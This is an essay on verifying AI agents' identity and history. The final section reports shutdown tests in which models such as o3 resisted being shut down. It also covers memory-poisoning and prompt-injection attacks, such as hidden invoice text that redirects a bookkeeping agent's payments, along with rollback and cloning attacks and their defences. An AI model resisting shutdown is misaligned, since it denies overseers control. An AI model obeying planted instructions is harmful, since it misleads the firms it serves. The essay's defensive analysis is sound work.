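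In the bookkeeping case, a fraudster might send an invoice in March with a line of hidden text stating that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. The agent saves this as a note, and the harness hashes the file and logs the result. Every check until June succeeds, while the agent pays the fraudster. If an employee then notices and corrects the account number by hand, the next check fails. The checks test only whether the notes have changed since the last logged hash, not whether they are true.

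Storing notes exactly as written makes them easy for an auditor to check, but it also seems to help an attacker who plants false content in them. *MemPoison* (2026) reports tests on ten agents without defences, in which planted content corrupted 55% to 67% of cases. Agents that kept intact records were the most vulnerable, while summarising the notes weakened the planted content somewhat. False content also did more damage when it came through a tool or another agent than when it came from the user. The log should therefore record where each note came from, so that the harness can block a change to a supplier's bank account when the only source is an invoice.

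Summaries are not a reliable defence, however. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in the result of a single tool call and followed it through later tasks in five memory systems, all of which were vulnerable. Some planted instructions survived rewriting with their meaning intact. They could also spread when an agent retrieved one, acted on it and saved a new note about what it had done. The new note also carried the instruction, so deleting the original would leave the instruction in memory.

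Memory commitments are useful for cleaning up after such an attack. The IETF draft acknowledges that a seal cannot detect false content, but it can show who committed to the content and when. If each note has its own hash, the auditor can find the March session in which the false account number first appeared. If the log also records which notes the agent had read before it wrote each new one, the auditor can trace the copies and list the payments that relied on them. The draft also recommends that agents treat recalled memory as data to re-evaluate and never as instructions. The bookkeeping agent would therefore check a supplier's bank account against the firm's own supplier list before each payment, even when the notes pass their hash check.

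## Rollbacks, copies and forks

An agent's notes can match the last hash in its log even when both are out of date. If a firm restores its bookkeeping agent's notes and log from a March backup, every hash and signature is still valid, and the agent can produce a fresh attestation quote. A second copy of the agent passes the same checks, because every running copy of a program has the same measurement.

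### How one history becomes two

Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, describe both problems with the same notation. The agent has a state s, here its notes and unfinished work. Each input i changes the state by a fixed rule f:

s_j = f(s_{j−1}, i_j)

Let s_0 be the state in the March backup. In April the finance director sends i_1, an instruction to ask before paying more than 2,000 euros. In June an invoice for 2,600 euros arrives as i_2.

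- Normally the agent moves to s_1 = f(s_0, i_1), which includes the limit, and then to s_2 = f(s_1, i_2), in which it holds the invoice and asks the director.
- After a rollback, someone has restarted the agent from s_0. It moves to s_2′ = f(s_0, i_2) and pays the 2,600 euros at once.

An agent cannot detect a rollback unaided. While it runs, it can keep hashes of its files in protected memory and notice if someone swaps a file, but a crash clears that memory. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) points out that a program that restarts on old data can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary crash.

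An agent can be cloned from its current state, without any old data. Suppose the agent in state s_2 has 1,500 euros left in its monthly budget, and someone starts a second copy from the same state. The original receives and pays an invoice for 1,200 euros, moving to s_3 = f(s_2, i_3). The copy receives and pays one for 450 euros, moving to s_3′ = f(s_2, i_3′). Each payment is within the budget, but together they total 1,650 euros, which exceeds it. Both agents log their payment as the next entry, with the correct previous hash and a valid signature, so anyone who sees only one of the two entries will take it for the agent's next action.

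Nobody can duplicate the running memory of a program protected by Intel's SGX, and data that the program seals on one machine can't be unsealed on another. But a machine's owner can start the same program on it any number of times, and every copy gets the same sealing key. Briongos and Soriente report in *No Forking Way* (2023) that Intel acknowledges nothing distinguishes such copies.

A program can distinguish itself from its copies by creating a new signing key at each start and never saving it. A verifier, such as a bank, could then tell two copies apart if somebody keeps a list of which key is current. If the program instead seals its key so that the key survives a restart, both copies get the same key. Creating a new key at each start also doesn't stop someone from restoring the program's old notes.

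### Counters that only go up

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that software can raise but never lower. When the agent saves its state, it raises the counter, for example from 40 to 41, and stores the new number inside the encrypted state. When it restarts, it compares the stored number with the counter. If someone has restored an old state from March that contains the number 12, the two don't match and the agent refuses to load it.

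This works as long as the hardware protects the counter, but a crash can cause a false alarm. If the power fails after the agent raises the counter but before it saves its state, the counter is at 41 and the newest saved state contains 40. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) notes that the program may then wrongly report that the operator rolled back the state. Some designs avoid this by repeating the interrupted step after the restart. This requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and an agent built on a language model usually does not.

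The counters that came with SGX were also slow and fragile. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) measured 80 to 250 milliseconds per increment, and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. An agent that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would use up a counter in three days, while one that saved once a minute would take two years. Reinstalling Intel's support software deleted all the counters. A reply on Intel's support forum says that no platform has the counter service any more. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel TDX and AMD SEV have no trusted counters either, so a firm has to add a separate security chip or use an outside counter service. A counter in a chip stays behind when the agent moves, so in March someone the auditor trusts would have had to transfer its value to the new machine.

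Counters don't stop clones. If the agent checks the counter only at the start, two copies started from state 40 both pass. Checking at every save may not help either, as Briongos and Soriente showed with BI-SGX, an open-source system for computing on private data. Other researchers had found that BI-SGX was open to rollback and had proposed using counters to fix it. Briongos and Soriente implemented the fix and started two copies. They paused the first after it had raised the counter, and let the second raise it again. Both copies then read the same value and saved different data under it, and the program would accept either version.

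### Seventy-two applications and a clone detector

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 SGX applications from two public lists and found 14 open to cloning. Three of the 14 used counters that protected them against rollback but not cloning. Another seven saved no state, so there was nothing to roll back, but an attacker could still run two copies and divide the users between them. The remaining four were open to both attacks.

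Nine of the 14 applications open to cloning were databases, the most of any type. This is a concern for AI agents because their stored notes are a kind of database. In the simplest attack, one user changes a record in the first copy while another user reads the old value from the second. The researchers reached the count of 14 mostly by assessing published designs, and more than half of the applications they examined had no complete public code. They did carry out the attack on BI-SGX.

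Briongos and Soriente's remedy, CloneBuster, lets copies on one machine detect each other through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs share. Each copy fills the same part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times reading it back. Another running copy pushes that data out, which slows the reads. In tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.999 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms (1 is perfect), and it slowed the application by at most 4%. It can be set to allow a fixed number of copies. Any program that deliberately fills the same part of the cache can trigger a false alarm, and CloneBuster can't detect a copy on another machine. Full protection requires combining it with a counter.

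The rollback problem also affects confidential virtual machines, the more common choice for AI work. *Chimera* (2026) lists TDX and SEV among the environments that still lack protection against it, and Chu and colleagues built their defence for AMD's confidential virtual machines. There is less evidence on cloning. Wilde and colleagues studied SGX systems and say only that they believe their findings apply elsewhere, because other designs have similar limits. AMD's measurements may be even less useful for telling machines apart, since *SoK* (2025) reports that the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware. The rate of 14 in 72 describes a particular set of SGX applications, and CloneBuster's results are also for SGX, so neither can be assumed to hold for virtual machines.

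### Counters kept by a group of machines

Matetic and colleagues designed ROTE to replace the chip's counter with one that a group of machines stores for each of its members. To save the agent's state, its machine increments the counter and sends the signed value to the others. They store the value and send it back. After a second round of confirmations, the machine saves the state. When the agent restarts, it retrieves the latest value from the group. An update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast local network.

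The group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines, where f is the number an attacker may have compromised and u is the number that may be unreachable. If f and u are both 1, the group needs four machines and can wait for three replies. Any two sets of three out of four have at least two machines in common, and at most one of those is compromised. So at least one uncompromised machine that stored the latest value will reply when the agent restarts.

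A crash of one machine therefore does no harm. Matetic and colleagues say that an attacker can break the protection only by resetting every machine in the group. A firm that owns all four can do this, so the auditor should want other parties to control some of them.

According to Briongos and Soriente, systems like ROTE can prevent both cloning and rollbacks, unless someone clones the group during set-up. A separate group would then verify each copy of the agent. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this, so if the firm appoints the administrator, the auditor must still trust the firm.

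Later systems offer more than a counter. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a replicated append-only ledger that keeps working if a minority of its protected machines crash. Chu and colleagues' Rollbaccine copies everything the agent writes to disk onto other protected machines, so the agent can recover missing notes, whereas a counter only lets it detect that its notes are old. Rollbaccine added at most 19% overhead in most tests, but throughput fell by 71% in a mail-server test that constantly forced data to disk.

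Rollbaccine also handles faked crashes, in which a machine keeps running beside its replacement. Every restarted machine must get a new identity from outside, and the group then ignores the old identity. If an attacker takes down all the machines at once, the agent stops rather than continuing on old data.

### Clients that compare histories

Brandenburger and colleagues' Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM) relies on the agent's clients, the people and programs that send it requests, instead of a counter. The agent numbers every request and links the requests in a hash chain. Each client keeps the number and hash from the last reply it received and includes both in its next request. The agent stops if they don't match its own record for that client.

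Suppose the director set the payment limit in request 25 and the March backup ends at request 12. After a rollback, the director's next message refers to request 25, which the agent has no record of, so it stops. But if a clerk's last request was number 10, which is in the backup, neither the clerk nor the agent detects the rollback. If the clerk submits the 2,600-euro invoice before the director writes again, the agent pays it.

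With two copies, the server can send the director's requests to one and the clerk's to the other. It can never put both clients on the same copy again without detection, because their histories no longer match. Each reply also includes the number of the latest request that a majority of clients are known to have seen. For a client cut off from the majority, that number stops rising. A cautious director could wait for the majority to see the new limit before relying on it.

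LCM handles non-malicious crashes well. If a client gets no answer, it resends the request marked as a repeat, and the agent either processes it or returns the saved result. The agent can also move to another machine, where the old copy verifies the new one by attestation and sends it the keys. In tests, an application using LCM ran at 72% to 98% of its speed without LCM.

LCM's clients share a key and have to trust each other, so it is better suited to departments of one firm than to an auditor who doubts the firm. It also has a weakness that matters especially for AI agents. Wilde and colleagues point out that if a program makes random choices, its host can send the same request to several copies and forward only the answer it prefers. A firm running a language model could ask ten copies whether to pay a doubtful invoice and forward the single "yes", and every client would still see one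 consistent history.

### A log with room for one next entry

Saving every state to a public log does not by itself prevent rollbacks, as Kaptchuk, Green and Miers explain in *Giving State to the Stateless*. The protected program sees the log only through the firm's computer, which can present an old copy of the log with the matching old state and then supply a new request.

Their solution fixes the request before the program runs:

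1. The firm posts a commitment to the next request on the log, labelled with the agent's identifier.
2. It gives the program the request, the saved state and the log, with proof that the log is genuine.
3. The saved state contains the number of the next step, say 42. The program runs only if the log has exactly 42 entries for this agent and the last one matches the request.
4. The program saves its new state with the number 43.

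The firm can still replay old states, but only with the requests that originally followed them. A copy that starts from the same state can't pay a different invoice, because entry 42 is already taken. The program also derives its random choices from a secret key and the request, so ten copies should give the same answer. (Rounding differences on a GPU might still change a language model's answer, in which case the firm could choose among them again.)

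After a crash, the firm runs the interrupted step again with the same request. This may produce the same payment order twice, so the bank should treat two orders numbered 42 as one.

The method stops rollbacks and clones if the program's key stays secret and the log has only one version. A keeper who shows a split view could offer two different 42nd entries, so the program would have to require witnesses' signatures. A blockchain can also split briefly, and it is slow. Wilde and colleagues give about 12 seconds between blocks for Ethereum and 10 minutes for Bitcoin. They also found new cloning attacks on three production-ready blockchains that use protected hardware. On one, Phala, an attacker could run two copies of a program and choose which one answered a query.

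### Choosing the legitimate branch

Kaptchuk and colleagues' log prevents a second branch from acting. A lease, which is a permission that expires, can do the same. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases to control how many copies run. If the bank accepts payments only from whoever holds a ten-minute lease, a replacement may have to wait up to ten minutes after a crash. LCM and CloneBuster only detect a fork, so the firm has to decide which branch continues.

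Suppose in June the original pays 1,200 euros and the copy pays 450 before anyone notices the copy. Both logs are valid, and several rules could settle which one counts.

| Rule | Who wins | How the rule can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The first checkpoint a witness saw | Whichever branch reported first | A network delay decides, or the firm holds one checkpoint back |
| The longer log | The busier branch | Someone pads a log with trivial tasks |
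| The original machine | The original | The machine fails, or the firm moves the agent for good reasons |
| The finance director's choice | Whichever branch the director names | The director may be the person under suspicion |

A log can enforce any of these rules, but its hashes don't determine which rule is better. If the rule is logged after the split, each branch can contain a rule that favours that branch. A rule logged in January, before the split, binds both branches, but only because the firm, the bank and the auditor agreed to it. Burke and colleagues take the same view of their own system, which enforces a policy on which old states the firm may restore. They treat the choice of policy as out of scope.

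The choice doesn't undo anything either. Both payments have left the account, and the surviving branch has to enter the other's payment in its books. (Nor does it settle which branch is the agent that the auditor reviewed in January, which is a philosophical question about division.)

### Branches that the firm wants

Some rollbacks are sensible. If May's summary dropped the warning about the supplier that sends every invoice twice, the firm may want to restore the old notes, but a counter that rejects every old state would prevent that.

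REBOUND, a system by Burke and colleagues, records a permitted rollback as a new version. Suppose the current notes are version 40 and the firm wants to restore version 30. REBOUND creates version 41 with the content of version 30, a pointer back to that version, and a record of who ordered the change and why. Versions 31 to 40 stay in the history. The firm can also mark a version as never to be restored, for example because it contains a fraudster's account number.

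REBOUND covers the versions, the marks and the log with one hash tied to the latest counter value, so an attacker who controls the disk can't show the administrator an old list in which the bad version still looks acceptable. A dishonest administrator can order a rollback but can't hide it. In tests on a software release system, REBOUND added less than a second to simple jobs and under 5% to complex ones. The firm still has to re-enter any correction it made after version 30.

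Running several copies can be just as legitimate. At the end of the month, the firm might open two sessions of the agent to clear a backlog, both starting from the same notes. A log can record this openly if an entry may have two successors and a later entry may include two previous hashes. Git, the software that most programmers use to track changes to code, records branches and merges in this way. For the bookkeeping agent, the log might contain:

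| Entry | Follows | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | Sessions A and B open, each with its own key; A may spend 1,000 euros and B 500 |
| A1 | 50 | A pays 980 euros |
| B1 | 50 | B pays 450 euros |
| B2 | B1 | B notes a supplier's new address |
| 51 | A1 and B2 | Sessions merge; both payments and the new address kept; both keys cancelled |

Entry 50 divides the 1,500-euro budget, which prevents the overspending in the earlier example, where each copy acted as if it had the whole amount. The bank can refuse any order signed with a key that is not in that entry. If each session creates its key at the start and never saves it, a secret third copy will have a different key and can't pay. It could still read invoices and answer questions without appearing in the log.

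The merge may also require someone to choose between conflicting notes. If A and B had recorded different addresses for the supplier, the hashes would show that the notes conflict but not which address is right. Entry 51 should then contain both addresses, which one the firm kept, and the name of whoever chose it.

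## Whether an unbroken history makes a system the same one

Suppose the bookkeeping firm logs every payment, restart and copy, independent witnesses countersign the checkpoints, and every attestation quote is genuine. The auditor then has a complete and true history from January to June. It is still unclear whether the agent in June is the one the auditor reviewed in January, because the recorded events may have changed that agent or replaced it with another.

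"The same" can mean qualitatively identical, which is being exactly alike, or numerically identical, which is being one and the same thing. When the firm copied the agent in June, the copy was exactly like the original, but there were two agents, and the firm could have switched off one and left the other running. A single thing can also change a great deal and remain the same thing. Locke's example, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, is an oak that grows from a small plant into a great tree and loses branches but is still the same oak. Comparing hashes shows only whether two things are exactly alike, so the copy's hash matches the original's, while a single system that changed over time, as the oak does, would no longer match its earlier hash.

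The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates what it takes for someone to persist from how others find out that they have. If a criminal left fingerprints just like yours, a court might rightly conclude that you were the criminal. But having those fingerprints is not what makes you the same person, since you could survive without fingers and someone else could have the same prints. A verified log might likewise be evidence that an agent is the same one. Alternatively, being the same agent might consist in having that unbroken log.

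### Chain of Consciousness

Alex, Charlie and colleagues (2026) come close to the constitutive view in *Chain of Consciousness*, which presents a log protocol of the same name as a way to prove that an AI agent has existed continuously. The authors are AI agents, part of a group of eight that a person, Adam Schoenfelder, created and directs. The group has used the protocol since March 2026, and by April its log had more than 3,000 entries.

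An agent stops when its session ends, and someone could replace it before the next session with a new program that has an invented past. To guard against this, the agent logs a hash of its memory, called a memory commitment, at the end of each session and a second hash when it restarts. If session 42 ends with the hash 58 and session 43 starts with 58, the matching entries link the two sessions. Alex @ Vibe Agent Making, in *How We Built a Cryptographic Provenance Protocol for AI Agents*, describes this as "cryptographically proving it's the same agent".

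The method does prevent some frauds, such as an intruder editing the notes overnight. The agents also anchor their log to Bitcoin, so nobody can produce six months of anchored history in an afternoon. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that the matching hashes do not protect against the operator, who controls both sessions, so they rely on the anchors for that. But the operator can also anchor a false entry.

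A match would prove that the agent is the same one only if no other agent could produce it, but if the firm starts two copies from the saved state, both will find 58. A mismatch doesn't end the agent's history, because the protocol records it and continues the chain. The firm could replace the model, the prompt and all the notes overnight, log 58 in the evening and 91 in the morning, and still have an unbroken chain. So by the protocol's own rules, a match is neither sufficient nor necessary for being the same agent, though it can be good evidence.

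The log also can't determine how many agents there are. Alex and colleagues require one chain per entity and treat their group of eight agents as one entity. If they wanted the agents to vote separately on protocol changes, they would have to keep eight chains.

TheHiveryIQ's *POEP* (2026), which describes a similar product, states the constitutive view that an agent's identity "is the Merkle root of its own work". Taken literally, this would give the agent a new identity with every log entry, because each entry changes the root. A more charitable reading is that the identity is the whole growing log. Philosophers have debated a similar idea about people and their memories for more than 300 years.

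### Memory, and two objections to it

Locke defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. In his view, a person extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, the resulting person would be the prince, although everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

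By this account, the June agent would have to be conscious of having done January's work. A log or a quote can't show that, though it can show the much weaker fact that the June agent started work with notes that a January session had written.

Locke realised that a mind might seem to remember doing something it never did. He could not rule this out, so he trusted God's goodness to prevent it where reward or punishment was at stake. An auditor can't trust the firm running an AI system in the same way, because the firm can edit the system's notes.

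Thomas Reid's objection uses the story of a boy who was beaten for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy flag as a young officer, and later became a general. When he captured the flag, he remembered the beating. As a general, he remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the beating. If memory is what makes someone the same person, the general is the young officer and the young officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*.

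The bookkeeping agent can run into the same problem. Suppose it made a note about a discount in January and still had that note when it settled a dispute in April. The May summary included the dispute but left out the discount. By the memory test, the June agent is the same as the April agent, and the April agent is the same as the January agent, but the June agent is not the same as the January agent.

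The usual fix is to count indirect links. The general is then the same person as the boy because a chain of overlapping memories connects them. A log can help here by showing that each session started with notes from the one before.

Butler raises a different objection in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He argues that consciousness of personal identity presupposes that identity and so cannot constitute it, just as knowledge presupposes truth and cannot make anything true. I can remember paying a fine only if I paid it. If someone else paid it, my apparent memory of paying is mistaken.

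The objection also applies to logs. Each entry in Chain of Consciousness includes the agent's identifier, which the software fills in on the assumption that the program now running is that agent. If having the same log were what made something the same agent, someone would first have to decide whose log each entry belongs in.

*Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* questions whether the circularity Butler objected to is unavoidable, and takes seriously the idea that a person is essentially aware of their own persistence, "a self-recorder so to say". This gives little support to the constitutive view of logs, because the record is the person's own awareness, not a file that someone else can keep or delete.

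Klein and Nichols (2012) point out that Reid and Butler still relied on memory as critical evidence of identity. In *Memory* (2006), a modern-English edition of his eighteenth-century essay, Reid writes that he cannot remember a past event without being convinced that he existed at the time. But he sees no necessary connection between remembering an event now and its having happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he thought identity could not be explained in terms of anything else. A few modern philosophers hold a similar view, and for them even a perfect log could only be evidence of identity.

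### The right kind of cause

Sydney Shoemaker developed a reply to Butler's objection. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, uses it to define quasi-memory, which is like memory but does not require that the person who remembers an experience is the one who had it. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if:

1. they have a belief about a past experience that seems to them like a memory,
2. somebody really had that experience, and
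3. the belief depends on the experience in the same way as a memory does, whatever that way is.

This avoids the circle because the second condition says only that *somebody* had the experience.

Matching hashes can't establish the third condition. Suppose the agent's notes say that a supplier sends every invoice twice. The agent may have written this in January after catching a duplicate. Or the agent may have missed the duplicates, and a clerk who heard about them from a colleague may have typed in exactly the same words. The hash is the same either way, but the note comes from the agent's own work only in the first case.

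A more detailed log could help tell the two cases apart. It might show that the duplicate arrived, that the model flagged it and that the harness saved the note a moment later, and an attestation quote could show that approved software wrote those entries. These records would be good evidence of what caused the note, but they would not settle whether reading a saved note depends on the past in the same way remembering does. Someone who reads in an old diary that they visited Lisbon may still not remember the trip.

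Another weakness of memory as a test is that people continue to exist during dreamless sleep, when they remember nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing about personal identity since the early twentieth century have therefore accepted some form of psychological continuity. Psychological continuity includes beliefs, intentions and character as well as memory, and it requires earlier mental states to cause later ones.

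Parfit distinguishes connectedness, which consists of direct links such as quasi-memories, from continuity, which needs only overlapping chains of such links. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has 200 notes in January and replaces a random fifth of them each month. Every month starts with four-fifths of the previous month's notes, so the chain never breaks. But by June only about 66 of January's notes are left (200 × 0.8⁵), and after 30 months there would probably be none. Parfit suggests that connectedness matters more than continuity for survival, which would make survival a matter of degree.

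A log with a hash for each note could provide these counts exactly, but it could not determine how many notes must survive for the agent to count as the same one. The counts can also be misleading. When the notes were summarized in May, their hashes changed, though most of their content may have survived. The switch to a new model in April changed none of the notes, but it may have changed how the agent handles doubtful invoices, which might be part of its character under a psychological theory.

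Philosophers also disagree about whether copying is the right kind of cause. In March the firm copied the agent's files to a new machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a human equivalent, in which all the mental contents of your brain are copied into another brain and the previous contents of both are erased. Shoemaker thinks you could survive this way, and Peter Unger thinks you could not. They would still disagree if a verifier had checked every byte of the transfer.

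### Bodies, hardware and the closest continuer

Bernard Williams argued that being the same person requires having the same body. In his example, a man alive today has all the memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. If that makes the man Fawkes, then a second man with the same memories would have just as good a claim to be Fawkes, and they can't both be him. Williams concluded that even a single such man would not be Fawkes, because he has a different body.

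Others hold that a human person is a biological organism, a view known as animalism. *An Argument for Animalism* (Olson, 2003) defends it. One argument for the view is that a human organism is sitting where you are and seems able to think. If you are something other than that organism, two thinkers are reading this sentence, and it is hard to see how you could know which one you are. Animalism also has an awkward result, since most animalists would say that if surgeons moved your brain into another head, you would be the organism left behind without a brain.

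Animalism is a theory about human beings and doesn't apply to a bookkeeping agent. The agent's nearest equivalent to a body is its server, which attestation is well suited to identifying. If nobody has stolen the key or relayed the quote, the auditor can establish that the agent changed servers in March. But it would be odd to conclude that the agent stopped existing when it moved. Williams's view also concerns people, and his reasons for caring about a human body may not apply to a rented server.

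Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, published in 1981, allows both physical and psychological links to count. A later thing is the original if it grew out of the original, is close enough to it, and is closer than any rival. If two rivals tie, neither is the original. A log can show what the June agent grew out of, but it can't rule out rivals, because the firm could be running another copy without logging it. The log also can't determine how much weight to give the notes, the model and the hardware when measuring closeness.

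Here is how three of these approaches would judge the changes up to May, given the same complete and true log:

| Change | Psychological continuity | Same hardware | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart (February) | Same agent, if its notes and settings came back | Same agent | Same agent |
| Move (March) | Same agent, if copying is the right kind of cause | Different agent | Same agent, if no closer copy stayed behind |
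| New model (April) | Depends on how much of its character came from the old model | Same agent | Same agent, if it is still close enough |
| Summary (May) | Same agent, but with weaker connections | Same agent | Same agent, if it is still close enough |

### One agent, two continuations

Copying an agent creates a problem that better records cannot solve. Suppose the firm stops the agent, copies its state to two new servers of the same type, wipes the old server and starts both copies. The copies are then equally good continuations of the agent. Call the agent before the split O and the copies A and B.

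1. A and B are equally good continuations of O.
2. If being such a good continuation is enough to be O, then A is O and B is O.
3. Two things that are each identical with O are identical with each other, so A is B.
4. But A is not B. A pays an invoice for 1,200 euros while B pays one for 450, and the firm can switch off either without the other.
5. Therefore, being such a good continuation is not enough to be O.

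Both A and B can have a flawless log that goes back to January, so an unbroken history isn't enough for numerical identity either.

Parfit discusses a human version, which he takes from David Wiggins. Surgeons put each half of Parfit's brain into a different body, and both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit considers three possibilities. He might survive as just one of them, but there is no reason it would be one rather than the other. He might be both, but they could live at opposite ends of the earth and would clearly be two people. Or he might not survive. But people have survived with half their brain destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one half reached a new body, and he asks how the other half doing so too could mean that he does not.

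An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on this argument identifies the premise that more "you-ish stuff" can't turn survival into non-survival. Many psychological-continuity theorists reject that premise and add a non-branching rule, by which a later being is you only if nobody else is also psychologically continuous with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the rule's strange result that, if copying counts as continuity, copying your brain's state into another brain would kill you even if it did you no physical harm. Under this rule, a technician who secretly started a copy of the bookkeeping agent in another building would likewise end the agent, even though the agent and its log hadn't changed.

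Parfit gives up the language of identity here. He says that the original person survives as two people without being either of them, because each has the relation to him that matters in ordinary survival. In his view, treating this as death would be like refusing a drug that doubles your lifespan, except that the extra years run at the same time. An auditor needs to know whether January's findings still apply. They apply equally to A and B at the moment of the split, and may apply less to each as it changes.

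David Lewis still described such cases in terms of identity. As Parfit later summarised his view, there were two persons all along, and they shared their early stages. They are like two roads that follow the same route for a while and then fork. If this is right, the auditor unknowingly reviewed two agents in January, and both still exist in June. The difficulty is that the number of agents in January then depends on what the firm does in June.

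On Nozick's theory, A and B continue O equally closely, so neither is O. If A had stayed on the old server, it might have counted as O because of its hardware, in which case B would be a new agent.

Some splits are temporary, like the two sessions that the firm opened at the end of a month and then merged. Parfit imagines dividing his mind during a maths exam to work on two calculations at once, then reuniting it to write up the better result. He counts this as one person throughout, partly because the separation is brief, and compares such a life to a river with islands. A log can record when a system splits and merges, but whether the separation lasted long enough to make two agents depends on the theory of identity, so the log alone can't settle it.

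### Recognising one branch

A registry can settle the matter in practice by recognising only one branch. Under the Chain of Consciousness rules, a planned copy gets a new identifier and starts its own log from zero, and Alex and colleagues call it "a new entity". If someone copies an agent without permission, the protocol treats the log with the earlier external timestamps as genuine by default, but suspends both until the operator resolves the conflict.

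If the registry recognises A because A's timestamp arrived first, a network delay could have given the name to B even if the agents themselves were no different. So the rule assigns a name without revealing which branch was O all along. Parfit probably wouldn't object, since he allows that people might decide such a question "for the sake of neatness" but denies that anything important depends on the answer.

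The name is useful in practice because the bank needs to know which branch may make payments. But different rights can go to different branches. Alex and colleagues let a planned copy cite its parent's history as part of its own background, but its voting power in the protocol's governance starts at zero. The bookkeeping firm could likewise attach January's review to both A and B but give the payment key only to A.

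There may also be no deeper fact to discover. Parfit remarks at the start of his paper that nobody thinks the question "Is it the same machine?" must always have an answer. Butler says that someone who swears the same tree has stood in a place for fifty years means only that it is the same for the purposes of property and common life. The firm probably means something similar when it says that it still uses the same agent, so it should specify the purpose, such as checking that the agent still follows the payment rules.

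### When the log is lost

Suppose that on 10 June a fault destroys the bookkeeping agent's log and every known copy, but the agent keeps working with the same notes, prompt, model and key. If having the log were what made it the same agent, it would have ceased to exist when the log was destroyed, and something else would have paid the invoices after that. If the auditor later found a forgotten copy, the original agent would presumably return. Yet neither event would have changed anything in the agent itself.

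Butler observes that remembering or forgetting can't alter the truth about the past. If the agent paid 1,200 euros in March, losing the record doesn't change that, though the auditor may no longer be able to prove it.

The auditor might still reasonably refuse to rely on January's review. Locke similarly allows courts to punish a man for what he did while drunk, even though he may not remember it, because the court can prove what he did and he can't prove that he was unconscious of it. Locke thinks this is just, given how little a court can know, but he expects God to judge differently. An auditor also has to decide on the available evidence, but rejecting an agent because it has no log does not make it a different agent.

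Chain of Consciousness does not treat a lost record as the end of an agent either. In its example, an agent crashes at entry 5,000 and the operator restores a backup that stops at entry 4,800. The agent logs the loss of about 200 entries and continues. Alex and colleagues consider an agent with honestly recorded gaps more trustworthy than one that claims never to have stopped.

Losing the log could matter more if the agent also used it as its memory. A psychological theory of identity might then count the loss as a serious break, because the agent would have lost what it knew. Losing an ordinary diary with no hashes or signatures would do the same damage.

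Someone could defend the constitutive view by comparing an agent to a limited company, which exists because of an official record. A company can replace all its staff and move to another city without becoming a different company, and it ends when it is struck off the register. A firm and its bank could likewise agree to use "agent" to mean whatever holds a certain registry entry. The firm's statement in June would then be true even if the firm had replaced every part of the software since January. But the auditor would learn from it only that the registry entry was the same, and January's tests were of the software.

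## Which part of an AI system has the identity

"The agent" that the auditor tested in January could refer to the set of weights, the process running them on one server, the few conversations in progress, the careful bookkeeper character that the software was playing, or the name and key that the firm had assigned. These don't all begin and end at the same time.

| Candidate | Begins | Ends | Many at once? | Record that would track it |
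|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | When training produces them | When someone deletes the last copy | Yes, as identical copies | Hash of the weights file |
| A running process | When a machine starts it | When it stops or crashes | No, a copy is another process | Attestation quote for a key created at the start |
| A conversation | With its first message | When nobody can continue it | Only if someone copies it | Log of its messages and the model behind each reply |
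| A character | When a model can first adopt it | When no model can any longer | Yes, in millions of conversations | None directly; tests of behaviour come closest |
| A named agent | When someone registers it | When someone retires it | Only if the registry allows branches | Registry entry, keys, log and memory commitments |

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the choice between such candidates the individuation problem, the question of which processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They note that the problem remains even for someone who regards AI minds as a useful fiction. Much of their argument is about what persists and what behaves consistently, which matters to an auditor whether or not the agent has a mind.

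### The weights and the machine

The weights are the easiest candidate to check but one of the least popular among philosophers. According to Beckmann and Butlin, David Chalmers rejects them for three reasons: a model in the strict sense is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that no single description of its character fits. Murray Shanahan makes a similar point in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, so he thinks it is misleading to speak of the model's beliefs. Auditing raises another problem. If the bookkeeping firm's provider rents the same weights to a poetry website, an auditor who identified the agent with its weights would have to say that January's review also covered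 the website's agent.

AI companies already have to make decisions that depend on which part of a system has the identity. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, which it made partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. If the goals belong to a conversation or a group of cooperating agents, preserving the weights won't have the intended effect. The paper also cites shutdown tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. That seems possible, but a change of wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

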